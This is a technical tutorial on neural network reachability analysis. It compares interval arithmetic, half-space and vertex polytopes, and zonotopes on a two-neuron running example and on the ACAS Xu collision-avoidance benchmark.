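# Set representations for neural network reachability analysis: zonotopes, star sets, half-spaces and facet-vertex incidence

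## What a reachability problem asks of a set representation

Neural network reachability analysis computes every output that a trained network can produce from a given set of inputs. It is a form of formal verification, which proves statements about programs instead of testing them. A test checks one input, but a network that takes real numbers has infinitely many, so it can pass a million tests and still fail on an untested input. Reachability analysis sends the whole input set through the network, layer by layer. If every point in the resulting output set satisfies a property, then the network's output satisfies that property for every input in the original set.

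A computer has to store the set at each step, and can do so as half-spaces, as vertices, as a zonotope, as a star set, or as vertices with a table of the facets they lie on. Each representation has to support the same few operations. An operation that takes almost no computation in one representation can take a great deal in another, and much of the research is about which computationally heavy operations to accept.

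### The network, the input set and the property

Reachability is an older question about software, namely whether a program can get from its starting states into a particular state, such as one where two processes use a resource that only one may use at a time. *An approach to reachability analysis for feed-forward ReLU neural networks* (2017) extended the question to neural networks, replacing the starting states with a set of input vectors and the particular state with a set of output vectors. These outputs are usually undesirable ones. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, remarks that nobody can define mathematically what it is to recognise a cat in an image, which rules out a proof that an image classifier is correct in general. To prove a safety property, one only has to describe a bad state and show that the network never reaches it.

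A ReLU network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes a vector x, computes the affine map z = Wx + b with weight matrix W and bias vector b, and applies ReLU(z) = max(0, z) to each entry of z. The last layer usually omits the ReLU. The entries of z are called pre-activations. A neuron is active if its pre-activation is positive, in which case ReLU leaves the value unchanged, and inactive if it is negative, in which case ReLU outputs 0.

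Write f for the function that the whole network computes. The input set X is a polytope, most often a box that gives each input a lower and an upper limit. The reachable set is

R = { f(x) : x in X },

and the unsafe region U consists of all outputs y that satisfy some list of linear inequalities. The network is safe on X exactly when R and U have no point in common. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, a survey of the field, state the same problem the other way round, with a set of desired outputs that has to contain R.

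A network with two inputs and two hidden neurons is enough to show most of what happens, and it serves as the running example:

z1 = x1 + x2/2

z2 = x1 − x2/2

y = ReLU(z1) + ReLU(z2)

Both inputs range over [−1, 1], and the output is unsafe if y is at least 2.45.

The simplest approach to this problem is interval arithmetic, which keeps only a lower and an upper bound for each neuron. The lower bound of a weighted sum is the bias plus each positive weight times its input's lower bound and each negative weight times its input's upper bound. The formula for the upper bound swaps the two input bounds. This gives both pre-activations the interval [−1.5, 1.5]. After ReLU, each neuron lies in [0, 1.5], so the sum y lies in [0, 3]. This interval includes values above 2.45, so it does not prove that y stays within that limit.

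The true range of y is [0, 2]. Both pre-activation intervals are exact, so the error comes only from the addition. z1 reaches 1.5 only when x2 = 1, and z2 reaches 1.5 only when x2 = −1. Separate intervals omit the fact that both neurons depend on the same x2, so the addition combines two values that never occur together. In the plane of z1 and z2, the pairs that can occur fill a tilted rectangle of area 4, while the two intervals describe a square of area 9 around it. The value y = 3 comes from the corner of the square at z1 = z2 = 1.5, which lies outside the rectangle.

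One can repair this by cutting up the input set. On a strip of the input square where x2 ranges over an interval of width w, the same arithmetic gives y ≤ 2 + w/2. The full square has w = 2 and the bound 3. Two strips give 2.5, which is still too high, and four strips give 2.25, which does prove the property. MaxSens, one of the methods in the survey by Liu and colleagues, works along these lines, with a grid over the input set. The trouble is that k cells per input make k^d cells for d inputs, so the approach is only practical for networks with few inputs. (It also helps to know which input to cut. Strips along x1 would have achieved nothing in the example.)

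### Exact analysis and over-approximation

Exact analysis computes R itself. ReLU is piecewise linear, so R is a union of finitely many polytopes, and comparing it with U shows whether the network is safe or unsafe. Over-approximation computes a larger set that contains R, often a single convex shape. If the larger set misses U, then so does R, and the network is safe. If the larger set overlaps U, the result is inconclusive, because the overlap may contain only points that no input produces. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (Urban and Miné, 2021) uses the standard term "false alarm" for a warning caused only by such points, as in the interval result above.

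A method is sound if it never declares an unsafe network safe. It is complete if, given enough time, it always decides whether the property holds. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always returns "unknown" is sound. Exact analysis is both sound and complete. A single pass of over-approximation is sound but not complete, and its value depends on how often it returns something other than "unknown".

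Whatever the method, soundness proofs usually assume exact arithmetic on real numbers, but computers round. Urban and Miné note that a tool may be sound only for such an idealised model, in which case this limitation should be stated.

### What a layer does to a set

*Reachability Analysis for Feed-Forward Neural Networks using Face Lattices* (Yang, Tran and colleagues, 2020) describes three basic operations on a polytope as it passes through a layer: an affine map, a cut by a hyperplane, and a projection onto that hyperplane. Checking whether the hyperplane intersects the polytope, which must happen before the cut, often takes most of the time.

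The affine map replaces every point x in the set with Wx + b. In the running example, it turns the input square into the tilted rectangle.

The next step is to find the smallest value l and the largest value u that each neuron's pre-activation takes on the set. If l is at least 0, the neuron is active everywhere on the set and ReLU changes nothing. If u is at most 0, the neuron outputs 0 everywhere on the set. The set needs special treatment only if l is negative and u is positive, in which case the neuron is called unstable. Both neurons in the running example are unstable.

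The standard tool for exact bounds is the linear program (LP), which is the problem of maximising or minimising a linear function of some variables under linear inequalities. The upper bound of z1 in the running example is the LP

maximise x1 + x2/2 subject to −1 ≤ x1 ≤ 1 and −1 ≤ x2 ≤ 1,

with the solution 1.5 at x1 = x2 = 1. The inequalities enclose a polytope, and a linear function on a polytope always reaches its maximum at a corner. The simplex method, the classic algorithm for LPs, moves from corner to corner for as long as the value improves. An LP solver also answers the plain yes-or-no question of whether any point satisfies all the inequalities, so it can tell an empty polytope from a non-empty one.

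For a box, interval arithmetic finds the same bounds without a solver. But cuts and affine maps soon produce sets with slanted faces, for which the interval bounds are too wide and the LP bounds are still exact. A single LP of this size is quick to solve, but each neuron needs two, and exact analysis has to solve both again for every piece the set has split into. Yang and colleagues describe the number of optimisation runs as the main weakness of star sets in exact analysis.

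An LP cannot express the whole network, because max(0, z) is not linear. For an unstable neuron, the polytope is therefore cut along the hyperplane z = 0 into two polytopes, one with z ≥ 0 and one with z ≤ 0. ReLU is linear on each, because the sign of z is fixed there.

The last operation in the layer, ReLU, leaves the part of the set with z ≥ 0 unchanged and sets the neuron's coordinate to 0 on the rest. This multiplies every point in the negative part by an identity matrix with one diagonal entry changed from 1 to 0, which flattens that part onto the hyperplane z = 0. In the running example, the two cuts along the axes divide the tilted rectangle into four pieces. The piece in which both pre-activations are positive stays as it is, two others collapse onto line segments along the axes, and the fourth shrinks to the origin. Each piece then enters the next layer separately and may be split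 again there.

### After the last layer

Another operation, at the output, tests for overlap with the unsafe region U. For a polytope in a suitable form, this is another LP, which checks whether any point satisfies both the inequalities of the output piece and those of U. Exact analysis has to run the test on every piece, and a single overlap shows that the network is unsafe.

The other operation works backwards from an unsafe output to the inputs that cause it. On the part of the input set that produces each piece, the network is a single affine map, y = Mx + d. Yang and colleagues therefore store each piece as that part of the input set, the matrix M and the vector d. M starts as the identity matrix and d as the zero vector. An affine layer with weights W and bias b changes M to WM and d to Wd + b, and zeroing a neuron sets the corresponding row of M and entry of d to 0. At the end, the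 unsafe inputs in that part are those x for which Mx + d satisfies the inequalities of U, and they form a polytope too.

Suppose the limit in the running example were 1.8 instead of 2.45. On the piece where both neurons are active, the two terms in x2 cancel and y = 2·x1, so the inputs with x1 ≥ 0.9 are unsafe. On the other pieces y never exceeds 1. The unsafe inputs therefore form a strip along the right-hand edge of the input square. Exact analysis finds the whole strip, whereas a search for counterexamples would have returned one point. Over-approximation does not guarantee that the unsafe points it finds are real, since a point in the enlarged set may not be the output of any input.

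### How many pieces there are

Each cut at most doubles the number of pieces, so n unstable neurons can produce up to 2^n pieces. The running example has two unstable neurons and reaches the maximum of four. In the input set, the pieces correspond to linear regions, the parts on which no ReLU changes state. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, call these activation regions and use "linear region" for a part of the input space on which the network's linear function stays the same. The two can differ when, for example, a whole layer outputs zero and many activation regions merge into one linear region. For typical weights the two counts are nearly equal, and verification papers seldom distinguish them.

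In the worst case there is probably no way around the exponential cost. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, a paper on a solver of the same name that extends the simplex method to ReLUs, proved that deciding such properties is NP-complete. Their proof builds logic out of neurons. If q1, q2 and q3 are each 0 or 1, then

1 − ReLU(1 − q1 − q2 − q3)

is 1 when at least one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. This is a logical "or". Add up k of these expressions, and the output can reach k exactly when some choice of inputs makes all of them true at once, which is the standard hard problem known as 3-SAT. (Extra neurons keep the real-valued inputs close to 0 or 1.) So a fast and complete method for all ReLU networks would also be a fast method for 3-SAT, and few computer scientists expect one.

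Real networks tend to be much kinder than that. One reason is plain geometry. The neurons of a first hidden layer cut the input space along hyperplanes, and n hyperplanes in d dimensions cannot realise every combination of signs once n is larger than d. Three lines in a plane make at most seven regions, since there is always one combination of sides that no point satisfies. The general formula, which Hanin and Rolnick quote from the theory of hyperplane arrangements, gives

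C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)

regions for hyperplanes in general position, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i things out of n. If n is at most d, the sum is 2^n. If n is much larger than d, it is roughly n^d/d!. For 50 neurons and 5 inputs it comes to 2,369,936, against a 2^50 of about 10^15.

Boundaries from deeper layers bend wherever they cross a boundary from an earlier layer, and bent boundaries can create many more regions. For some weights, the number of regions grows exponentially with depth, but Hanin and Rolnick proved that it does not on average. For networks with random weights, and under conditions on the gradients and biases, the expected number of regions per unit of input volume is at most (T·N)^d/d!, where N is the number of neurons in the whole network and T is a constant that does not depend on the depth. They also trained networks on MNIST, a collection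 of handwritten digits, and counted regions in two-dimensional slices of the input space. The count started near N²/2, dipped a little during training and then recovered, without ever rising sharply.

These are averages, and a particular trained network can be worse. The proof also depends on constants that training might in principle inflate, and the evidence on whether it does is experimental. Still, because the exponent in the bound is the number of inputs, exact analysis has a better chance on networks with few inputs. A controller with five inputs benefits greatly, but an image classifier with hundreds or thousands of pixels may have more inputs than unstable neurons, in which case the formula for a single layer gives 2^n again.

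The size of the input set also matters, since a small set leaves most neurons stable. Fixing one neuron as active or inactive can also fix others later in the network. Katz and colleagues often found that after they split on about 10% of the ReLUs, the tighter bounds fixed all the rest.

### The ACAS Xu benchmark

Almost every exact analysis method has been tested on ACAS Xu, a set of networks that Katz and colleagues introduced as a verification problem. The Airborne Collision Avoidance System Xu gives an unmanned aircraft turning advice when another aircraft, the intruder, comes near. Its developers stored this advice in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which was too large for certified avionics hardware, so they explored replacing it with neural networks totaling under 3 megabytes.

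There are 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation. Each has 5 inputs, 6 hidden layers of 50 ReLU neurons, and 5 outputs. The inputs are the distance and angle to the intruder, the intruder's heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. The outputs are scores for five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The advisory with the lowest score is chosen, which is easy to get backwards when reading the properties. Katz and colleagues defined ten properties, of which only the first four apply to many networks.

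| Property | Situation | Unsafe if | Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The intruder is far away and much slower than the own aircraft | the score for "clear of conflict" is above 1,500 | 45 |
| 2 | As in property 1 | "clear of conflict" has the highest score, so that it is the worst option | 36 |
| 3 | The intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the own aircraft | "clear of conflict" has the lowest score, so that the network advises it | 42 |
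| 4 | The intruder is directly ahead and moving away, but more slowly than the own aircraft | "clear of conflict" has the lowest score | 42 |

All four properties fit the general form, with a box of inputs for the situation and a short list of linear inequalities for the unsafe region. Property 3 has four inequalities, each requiring the score for "clear of conflict" to be no larger than one of the other scores. Katz and colleagues found violations of property 2 in 35 of the 36 networks it covers, which they attributed to a harmless bias towards repeating the previous advisory. The benchmark therefore tests whether a method can find violations as well as prove that there are none.

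The properties also differ greatly in difficulty. Properties 3 and 4 confine the intruder to a distance of 1,500 to 1,800 feet and a narrow angle. Properties 1 and 2 put no limit on its angle or heading, so their input boxes are far larger and presumably contain many more linear regions. Reluplex made about 24,000 case splits to prove property 4 on all 42 networks. On property 1, it made about 1.5 million for 41 networks and timed out on the other four.

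## Describing sets by half-spaces or by vertices

One can store a polytope as a list of its facets or a list of its vertices. Either list determines the set exactly. Cutting the polytope is easy with facets and hard with vertices, and the reverse is true of applying an affine map. The first exact polytope method for ReLU networks therefore repeatedly converted between the two lists.

### Half-spaces

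A half-space is everything on one side of a hyperplane, so a single linear inequality describes it. The half-space representation stores a polytope as the points that satisfy several inequalities at once,

{ x : Ax ≤ c },

with one row of the matrix A and one entry of the vector c for each inequality. The input square of the running example has four rows: x1 ≤ 1, −x1 ≤ 1, x2 ≤ 1 and −x2 ≤ 1.

Cutting a set described by half-spaces adds one row to its list of inequalities. For example, keeping the part where z1 ≥ 0 only requires appending −z1 ≤ 0. The list grows with every cut, and the new row can make older ones redundant. Checking whether a row is redundant requires solving a linear program (LP), as does checking whether a piece is empty or computing each bound of a neuron.

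The affine map z = Wx + b is easy if W has an inverse. One substitutes x = W⁻¹(z − b) into every row and gets

{ z : AW⁻¹z ≤ c + AW⁻¹b }.

In the running example x1 = (z1 + z2)/2 and x2 = z1 − z2, so the tilted rectangle is

−2 ≤ z1 + z2 ≤ 2 and −1 ≤ z1 − z2 ≤ 1,

which is still four rows.

W has no inverse if it sends different points to the same place. ReLU does this whenever it sets a coordinate to 0. Take the piece of the rectangle where z1 ≥ 0 and z2 ≤ 0. ReLU replaces z2 by 0, so the flattened piece contains every z1 for which at least one z2 satisfies all the rows. To find these values, one has to eliminate z2. The rows that contain z2 can each be rearranged as a bound on it:

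- lower bounds: z2 ≥ z1 − 1 and z2 ≥ −z1 − 2
- upper bounds: z2 ≤ 0, z2 ≤ 2 − z1 and z2 ≤ z1 + 1

A suitable z2 exists exactly when no lower bound on z2 exceeds an upper bound. Pairing each lower bound with each upper bound gives 2 × 3 = 6 conditions on z1 alone. One is z1 − 1 ≤ 0, or z1 ≤ 1, and two others hold for every z1. The row z1 ≥ 0 doesn't contain z2, so it carries over unchanged. Each of the remaining three conditions is weaker than z1 ≤ 1 or z1 ≥ 0, so the flattened piece is the segment from z1 = 0 to z1 = 1.

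This procedure is Fourier–Motzkin elimination, and its weakness is the multiplication. With p lower and q upper bounds, p + q rows turn into p·q. A hundred rows that divide evenly become 2,500, and if those divide evenly over the next variable, they become 1,562,500. Most of the new rows are redundant, but it takes an LP each to find out which. (A set that satisfies an equation containing the variable is easier. One can solve the equation for that variable and substitute, and the number of rows does not grow.)

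### Vertices

The vertex representation stores the corners v1, …, vk. The polytope is their convex hull, which consists of all weighted averages

λ1·v1 + … + λk·vk, with every λi ≥ 0 and λ1 + … + λk = 1.

An affine map sends a weighted average of points to the same weighted average of their images, so mapping each vertex is enough, whether or not W has an inverse. The corners of the input square go to (1.5, 0.5), (0.5, 1.5), (−1.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, −1.5). A linear function reaches its minimum and maximum at corners, so the bounds of z1 are the smallest and largest first entries, −1.5 and 1.5, and no LP is needed. Flattening only requires setting the relevant entry of each vertex to 0. Some of the resulting points may no longer be corners. These points take up space but do not change the set.

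Cutting the rectangle along the line z1 = 0 is harder. The line leaves two corners on each side and creates a new corner wherever it crosses an edge. The edge from (0.5, 1.5) to (−1.5, −0.5) crosses it at (0, 1), and the edge from (−0.5, −1.5) to (1.5, 0.5) crosses it at (0, −1). But a list of the four original corners does not record which pairs form edges and which form diagonals. Both diagonals cross the line at (0, 0), which is not a corner because it lies between the two new ones.

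A program that has only the list can join every vertex on one side to every vertex on the other and keep all the crossing points. This gives the correct set, with far too many points. If a hyperplane halves a ten-dimensional cube parallel to two of its faces, there are 512 vertices on each side and 262,144 pairs, of which only 512 are edges. Weeding out the rest takes an LP per point. It is the same multiplication as in variable elimination, with the vertices on the two sides in place of the lower and upper bounds. (Some later methods also store which vertices lie on which facets, so that they can find the edges.)

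After cuts along both axes, the piece of the running example with both neurons active is a pentagon with corners (0, 0), (1, 0), (1.5, 0.5), (0.5, 1.5) and (0, 1). The output y = z1 + z2 is 0, 1, 2, 2 and 1 at these corners. On the other pieces y is at most 1, so y never reaches 2.45 and the network is safe. Checking the vertices is enough here because the unsafe region is a single half-space. If several inequalities define the region, as in property 3 of ACAS Xu, a piece can overlap it without having a vertex inside it, and the program must solve an LP over the weights λ.

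### The cost of converting

An obvious plan is to cut with half-spaces, map with vertices and convert in between. The difficulty is that one list can be short while the other is enormous. A cube in 10 dimensions has 20 half-spaces, two per coordinate, and 2^10 = 1,024 vertices. The cross-polytope, which generalises the octahedron, is the set

|x1| + |x2| + … + |x10| ≤ 1,

and has the opposite counts. Its 20 vertices lie at distance 1 from the centre along each axis in both directions, and it needs 1,024 half-spaces, one for each choice of signs in ±x1 ± x2 … ± x10 ≤ 1. No conversion algorithm can avoid this, since writing down the result already takes that long.

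In n dimensions, n independent rows hold with equality at each vertex. The simplest conversion from half-spaces to vertices tries every choice of n rows, solves the equations and discards solutions that violate another row. For the ten-dimensional cube, that means trying 184,756 choices to find 1,024 vertices. Better algorithms start from a simple polytope and add the half-spaces one at a time, repeating the vertex cut described above.

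The choice between half-spaces and vertices matters more as the number of inputs grows. An ACAS Xu input box has 5 dimensions and at most 32 vertices. If all 784 pixels of an image may vary, the input box has 1,568 half-spaces and about 10^236 vertices, so one can't write even the input set as a vertex list.

### The first exact polytope method

Xiang, Tran and Johnson (2017), in *Reachable Set Computation and Safety Verification for Neural Networks with ReLU Activations*, compute the reachable set layer by layer as a list of polytopes in half-space form. For a layer with n neurons, their algorithm goes through all 2^n patterns of active and inactive neurons and, for each pattern, adds the inequalities that fix the signs of the pre-activations. Many of the resulting polytopes are empty. The algorithm applies the layer's affine map to the rest and sets the inactive neurons to 0.

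Liu and colleagues call this algorithm ExactReach and implement it in a slightly different order, with the affine map before the cuts. They write a pattern as a diagonal matrix P with a 1 for each active neuron and a 0 for each inactive one. The sign conditions are (I − 2P)z ≤ 0, and the output piece is the image under P of the set that satisfies them. (The theorem in the 2017 paper omits the multiplication by P when a pattern mixes active and inactive neurons, although the derivation includes it. As stated, the theorem would let negative values through the ReLU.) To apply the affine map, their program converts the polytope to vertices, maps them and converts the result back to half-spaces.

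Xiang and colleagues tested the method on a random network with 3 inputs, 2 outputs and 7 hidden layers of 7 neurons. The worst case is 2^49 polytopes, about 5.6 × 10^14, but the actual count grew only from 20 after the first layer to 1,250 at the end. The computation took 1,238 seconds on a laptop, or 705 seconds with four cores. They also ran 8,000 sample inputs through the network, and every output fell inside the computed set. This check can reveal missing outputs, but it can't rule out that the set is too large.

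The number of polytopes was modest, but the algorithm tries 2^n patterns per polytope in a layer of n neurons. It tries 128 patterns in a layer of 7 neurons and would have to try about 10^15 in an ACAS Xu layer of 50, where nearly all of them would be empty.

In 2019, Tran, Musau and colleagues removed this obstacle in *Parallelizable Reachability Analysis Algorithms for Feed-Forward Neural Networks* by processing one neuron at a time. Their program first solves LPs for the bounds of every neuron in the layer and skips neurons that are active everywhere. If a neuron is unstable, the program cuts the polytope at z = 0 and flattens the negative part. It then deletes the flattened part if the positive part contains it.

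This leaves two polytopes instead of four in the running example. The cut along z1 = 0 produces a quadrilateral and a flattened segment. The cut along z2 = 0 then divides the quadrilateral into the pentagon and a part that flattens onto one of the pentagon's edges, so the program deletes that part. This cut also divides the segment, and the program deletes the negative half because it shrinks to the origin, which is already in the other half. That other half lies inside the pentagon, but the program keeps it because it compares only two parts of the same polytope. The deletions leave the reachable set unchanged. The method stores each piece only in the coordinates of the current layer, so it keeps no record of which inputs produced it.

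Tran and colleagues used the method to prove properties 3 and 4 for several ACAS Xu networks on a four-core computer. In the network names below, the first number stands for the previous advisory and the second for the time until loss of vertical separation.

| Property | Network | Polytopes in the reachable set | Time to compute them (s) | Time for the safety test (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2-4 | 345 | 4,636 | 2.2 |
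| 3 | 2-9 | 188 | 2,136 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 5-9 | 107 | 1,036 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 2-9 | 16 | 249 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 3-8 | 295 | 3,281 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 5-7 | 34 | 522 | 0.7 |

The computation takes roughly 10 to 16 seconds per polytope in the result, which is very slow for sets that come from a five-dimensional box.

For larger problems they offered two over-approximations. A "lazy" scheme replaces the set with the smallest box around it after each affine map, so nothing has to be cut. A "mixing" scheme starts with exact analysis and, once the number of polytopes exceeds a chosen limit, merges them into boxes and continues lazily. They compared both schemes with exact analysis on a network with 784 inputs and 141 neurons, trained to output the digit in an image as a number. With 7 pixels of an image of a 1 free to vary, the exact output range was 0.910 to 0.956. Mixing gave 0 to 2.31 and the lazy scheme 0 to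 10.22, so only exact analysis proved that the network still recognised the digit. Exact analysis took 244 seconds on one core, and the lazy scheme took 0.005 seconds. Varying only 7 pixels presumably helped, because it limits the input box to 128 vertices.

In *Star-Based Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, Tran, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues later ran the exact polytope method on 17 ACAS Xu problems with 90 cores and a one-hour limit. It finished 10, each more slowly than Reluplex, which solved all 17 without parallel computing. Star sets were on average more than 70 times faster than the polytope method.

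The safety test took less than three seconds in every case in the table, so it does not explain why the method was slow. According to the 2019 paper, the last two layers usually take more than half the time needed to compute the reachable set. Many polytopes enter those layers, and each carries the inequalities from all the earlier cuts. Neither that paper nor the one from 2017 measures how the time divides among maps, cuts and LPs. The star-set paper attributes the slowness to the affine map, while Yang and colleagues, writing about polytope methods in general, attribute it to finding where polytopes intersect the neurons' hyperplanes. Both papers propose a replacement, but the affine map plausibly did take much of the time, because a conversion can produce very long lists.

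### Where half-spaces remain

Later methods store the sets between layers in other ways but still use half-spaces to state the problem. Each input limit is a half-space, and so is each inequality that defines the unsafe region. Every ReLU cut adds another half-space, either z ≥ 0 or z ≤ 0.

None of these uses requires variable elimination, because a half-space can be carried backwards through an affine map without an inverse. If y = Mx + d, then the inequality a·y ≤ g holds exactly when

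(aM)·x ≤ g − a·d,

whatever the matrix M is. In the running example, the cut z1 ≥ 0 becomes x1 + x2/2 ≥ 0 in the input square.

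## Enclosing the output in one pass with zonotopes

Exact analysis has to follow every piece that the cuts produce. Where a ReLU would split the set, the zonotope method over-approximates by making the set slightly larger instead. A single set then passes through the whole network, and no layer needs an LP.

### Centre, generators and factors

A zonotope is a set of the form

{ c + G·e : every entry of e lies in [−1, 1] }.

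The vector c is the centre, the columns of the matrix G are the generators, and the entries of e are the factors. Each factor controls how far a point moves along its generator, and the factors vary independently. Flipping the signs of all factors turns c + G·e into c − G·e, so every zonotope is symmetric about its centre.

A box is a zonotope with one generator per coordinate. If a coordinate ranges from l to u, its centre is (l + u)/2 and its generator has the single non-zero entry (u − l)/2. An image with 784 free pixels therefore needs only 784 generators. The input square of the running example is x1 = e1 and x2 = e2.

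The affine map is exact and works whether or not W has an inverse:

W(c + G·e) + b = (Wc + b) + (WG)·e.

The number of generators stays the same. In the running example, the map gives

z1 = e1 + e2/2 and z2 = e1 − e2/2,

which is the tilted rectangle, with generators (1, 1) and (1/2, −1/2).

Bounds are almost as easy. Coordinate i equals its centre plus a sum of terms Gij·ej. Each term is at most |Gij|, and because the factors are independent, all terms can reach their maximum together. The coordinate therefore ranges over

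ci − Σj |Gij| to ci + Σj |Gij|.

For z1 this is 0 ± (1 + 1/2), or [−1.5, 1.5]. These are the exact bounds of the zonotope, and they cost one addition per generator. The same formula bounds any linear function of the coordinates, so testing the output against a single half-space takes one sum. (An unsafe region with several inequalities may still need an LP.)

So far the bounds are the same as those from interval arithmetic. The zonotope gives tighter bounds when neurons are added together, because the neurons share factors. Interval arithmetic puts z1 + z2 in [−3, 3]. In the zonotope, the e2 terms cancel, leaving 2·e1, which has the correct range of [−2, 2]. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall, 2025) gives a simpler case. If x lies in [−1, 1], interval arithmetic puts x − x in [−2, 2], whereas a zonotope represents x as e1 and gives e1 − e1 = 0.

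### Replacing a ReLU by a band

A stable neuron causes no error. The output of an unstable neuron is not an affine function of the factors, so a zonotope can only enclose it. In *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* (2018), Singh, Gehr and colleagues introduced a system called DeepZ, which replaces ReLU(z) by

s·z + m + m·e′, with s = u/(u − l) and m = −u·l/(2(u − l)).

Here l and u are the bounds of z, and e′ is a new factor that appears nowhere else.

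The formula comes from plotting ReLU(z) for z between l and u and enclosing the graph between two parallel lines of slope s, which form a parallelogram with the vertical lines at l and u. For s between 0 and 1, the difference ReLU(z) − s·z is 0 at z = 0 and grows in both directions, reaching −s·l at z = l and (1 − s)·u at z = u. The lower line is therefore y = s·z, and the upper line has to lie above it by the larger of those two values.

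The area of the parallelogram is this height times u − l. As s increases, −s·l grows and (1 − s)·u shrinks, so the larger of the two is smallest where they are equal. Solving −s·l = (1 − s)·u gives s = u/(u − l), and the height is then −u·l/(u − l), which is 2m. The line halfway up the parallelogram is s·z + m, and the new factor moves the point up or down from it by at most m. Slopes outside the range from 0 to 1 make the parallelogram taller, because the height exceeds u when the slope is negative and exceeds −l when the slope is above 1, and 2m is smaller than both.

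The step is sound because ReLU(z) always lies between the two lines, so for every z some value of e′ in [−1, 1] gives exactly ReLU(z). The other coordinates keep their factors, so the new zonotope still contains every vector the layer can produce. Each unstable neuron in the layer gets its own slope and new factor.

With the best slope, the parallelogram has area −u·l, which is twice the area of the smallest convex set that contains the graph, the triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). A triangle isn't symmetric about any point, so no zonotope can have that shape.

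"Least area" refers only to area in the input-output plane of a single neuron. Singh and colleagues note that minimising the volume of the entire zonotope instead would take too much computation and would rule out treating neurons one at a time. They derive similar bands for the smooth activation functions sigmoid and tanh, where the slope is the smaller of the function's derivatives at l and u.

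### The result on the running example

Both neurons have l = −1.5 and u = 1.5, so s = 0.5 and m = 2.25/6 = 0.375. The two outputs of the hidden layer become

- 0.375 + 0.5·e1 + 0.25·e2 + 0.375·e3
- 0.375 + 0.5·e1 − 0.25·e2 + 0.375·e4

and their sum is

y = 0.75 + e1 + 0.375·e3 + 0.375·e4.

The absolute values of the generator entries add up to 1.75, so y lies in [−1, 2.5]. The true range is [0, 2], and intervals gave [0, 3]. The upper bound is tighter than the interval bound because the e2 terms cancel, but it is still above the limit of 2.45, so the zonotope does not prove the property.

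The zonotope's lower bound is looser than the interval bound. A sum of two ReLU outputs can't be negative, but the zonotope includes points on the lower line y = s·z, which is below zero wherever z is negative. Each method gives one tighter bound, so a program that runs both can intersect the results to get [0, 2.5].

No pair of slopes brings the upper bound below 2.5. With slope 0 for both neurons, for example, the zonotope gives [0, 3], the same range as the intervals.

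Cutting the input square helps. On the half with x2 between 0 and 1, the pre-activations range over [−1, 1.5] and [−1.5, 1], the slopes become 0.6 and 0.4, and m falls to 0.3 for both neurons, which gives an output range of [−1, 2.3]. The other half gives the same range by symmetry, so two strips are enough to prove the property, whereas intervals needed four. Cutting along x1 also works, with upper bounds of 2.25 and 0.75 on the two halves, although it did not improve the interval bounds.

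### Why a zonotope is hard to cut

Exact analysis would cut a zonotope at z = 0, which usually leaves parts that aren't symmetric about a point and so aren't zonotopes. In the running example, the part of the hidden layer's set with both neurons active is a pentagon. A polygon that is symmetric about a point has an even number of corners, so a zonotope can only enclose the pentagon. Star sets and constrained zonotopes can represent it exactly because they store the inequality that defines the cut.

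*AI2* (Gehr, Mirman and colleagues, 2018) cuts zonotopes despite the error this introduces. It encloses each of the two parts in its own zonotope, sets the neuron to 0 in the part where it is negative, and then joins both parts into a single zonotope.

One way to enclose a part is to narrow the ranges of the factors. In the running example, z1 ≥ 0 means e1 + e2/2 ≥ 0, which rules out values of e1 below −0.5 but leaves the range of e2 unchanged. The narrowed zonotope still contains a point with z1 = −1, at e1 = −0.5 and e2 = −1. The join then adds more points, and Singh and colleagues name the join as the main reason AI2's treatment of ReLU is slow and imprecise. DeepZ does not need the cut or the join.

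AI2 can also postpone the join by storing a list of up to N zonotopes. When a cut makes the list too long, it joins the two whose bounding boxes have the closest centres. This brings the method closer to exact analysis, and the user controls the extra computation by choosing N.

### Growth and accumulated error

Every unstable neuron adds a generator. An ACAS Xu network has 300 hidden neurons, so an analysis that starts with 5 generators can end with 305. This is far fewer than the 2^300 pieces that exact analysis might produce in the worst case, but the generators can still take a lot of memory in large networks, because each one has an entry for every neuron in the current layer. A layer of 10,000 neurons with 10,000 generators requires 100 million numbers, all of which the next affine map must transform.

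The errors also build up. The value of z1 determines e3, because it fixes how far ReLU(z1) lies above or below the middle of the band. The zonotope drops that connection, so later layers can combine e3 with the other factors in ways that never occur. Wider sets also produce wider bounds, which make more neurons look unstable. If the running example applied another ReLU to y, that ReLU would change nothing, because y is never negative. But the zonotope has a lower bound of −1 for y, so the method would treat the neuron as unstable and add a generator with m = 2.5/7, or about 0.36.

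The order of a zonotope is its number of generators divided by its dimension. Order reduction limits the number of generators by replacing some of them with a box that encloses their combined effect. The half-width of the box in each coordinate is the sum of the absolute values of the replaced generators' entries in that coordinate. This is sound because the new zonotope contains the old one.

After the ReLU step in the running example, the hidden layer's zonotope has the generators

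(0.5, 0.5), (0.25, −0.25), (0.375, 0) and (0, 0.375).

To get from four generators to three, one can replace the last three by a box. Its half-width is 0.25 + 0.375 = 0.625 in both coordinates, so the new generators are

(0.5, 0.5), (0.625, 0) and (0, 0.625).

Each neuron still has the same bounds, −0.75 and 1.5, and the area of the zonotope grows only from 3.81 to 4.06, but the output range widens from [−1, 2.5] to [−1.5, 3]. The generator (0.25, −0.25) represents x2 pushing the two neurons in opposite directions, and these effects cancel in the output. Boxing the generator removes this dependence between the neurons, so the effects no longer cancel. A common rule is to box the generators closest to a coordinate axis, measured by the sum of the absolute entries minus the largest one. Applying this rule here would select the same three generators, because the measure does not depend on the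 next layer.

### The tests of 2018

Gehr and colleagues tested AI2 on image classifiers for MNIST and CIFAR-10. They took ten images from each dataset and let every pixel with a value of at least 1 − δ brighten independently of the others. They used six values of δ from 0.001 to 0.085, which gave 60 properties per dataset. At the largest δ, one image of an 8 had 84 such pixels. The resulting input set has 2^84 vertices, but a zonotope represents it with 84 generators.

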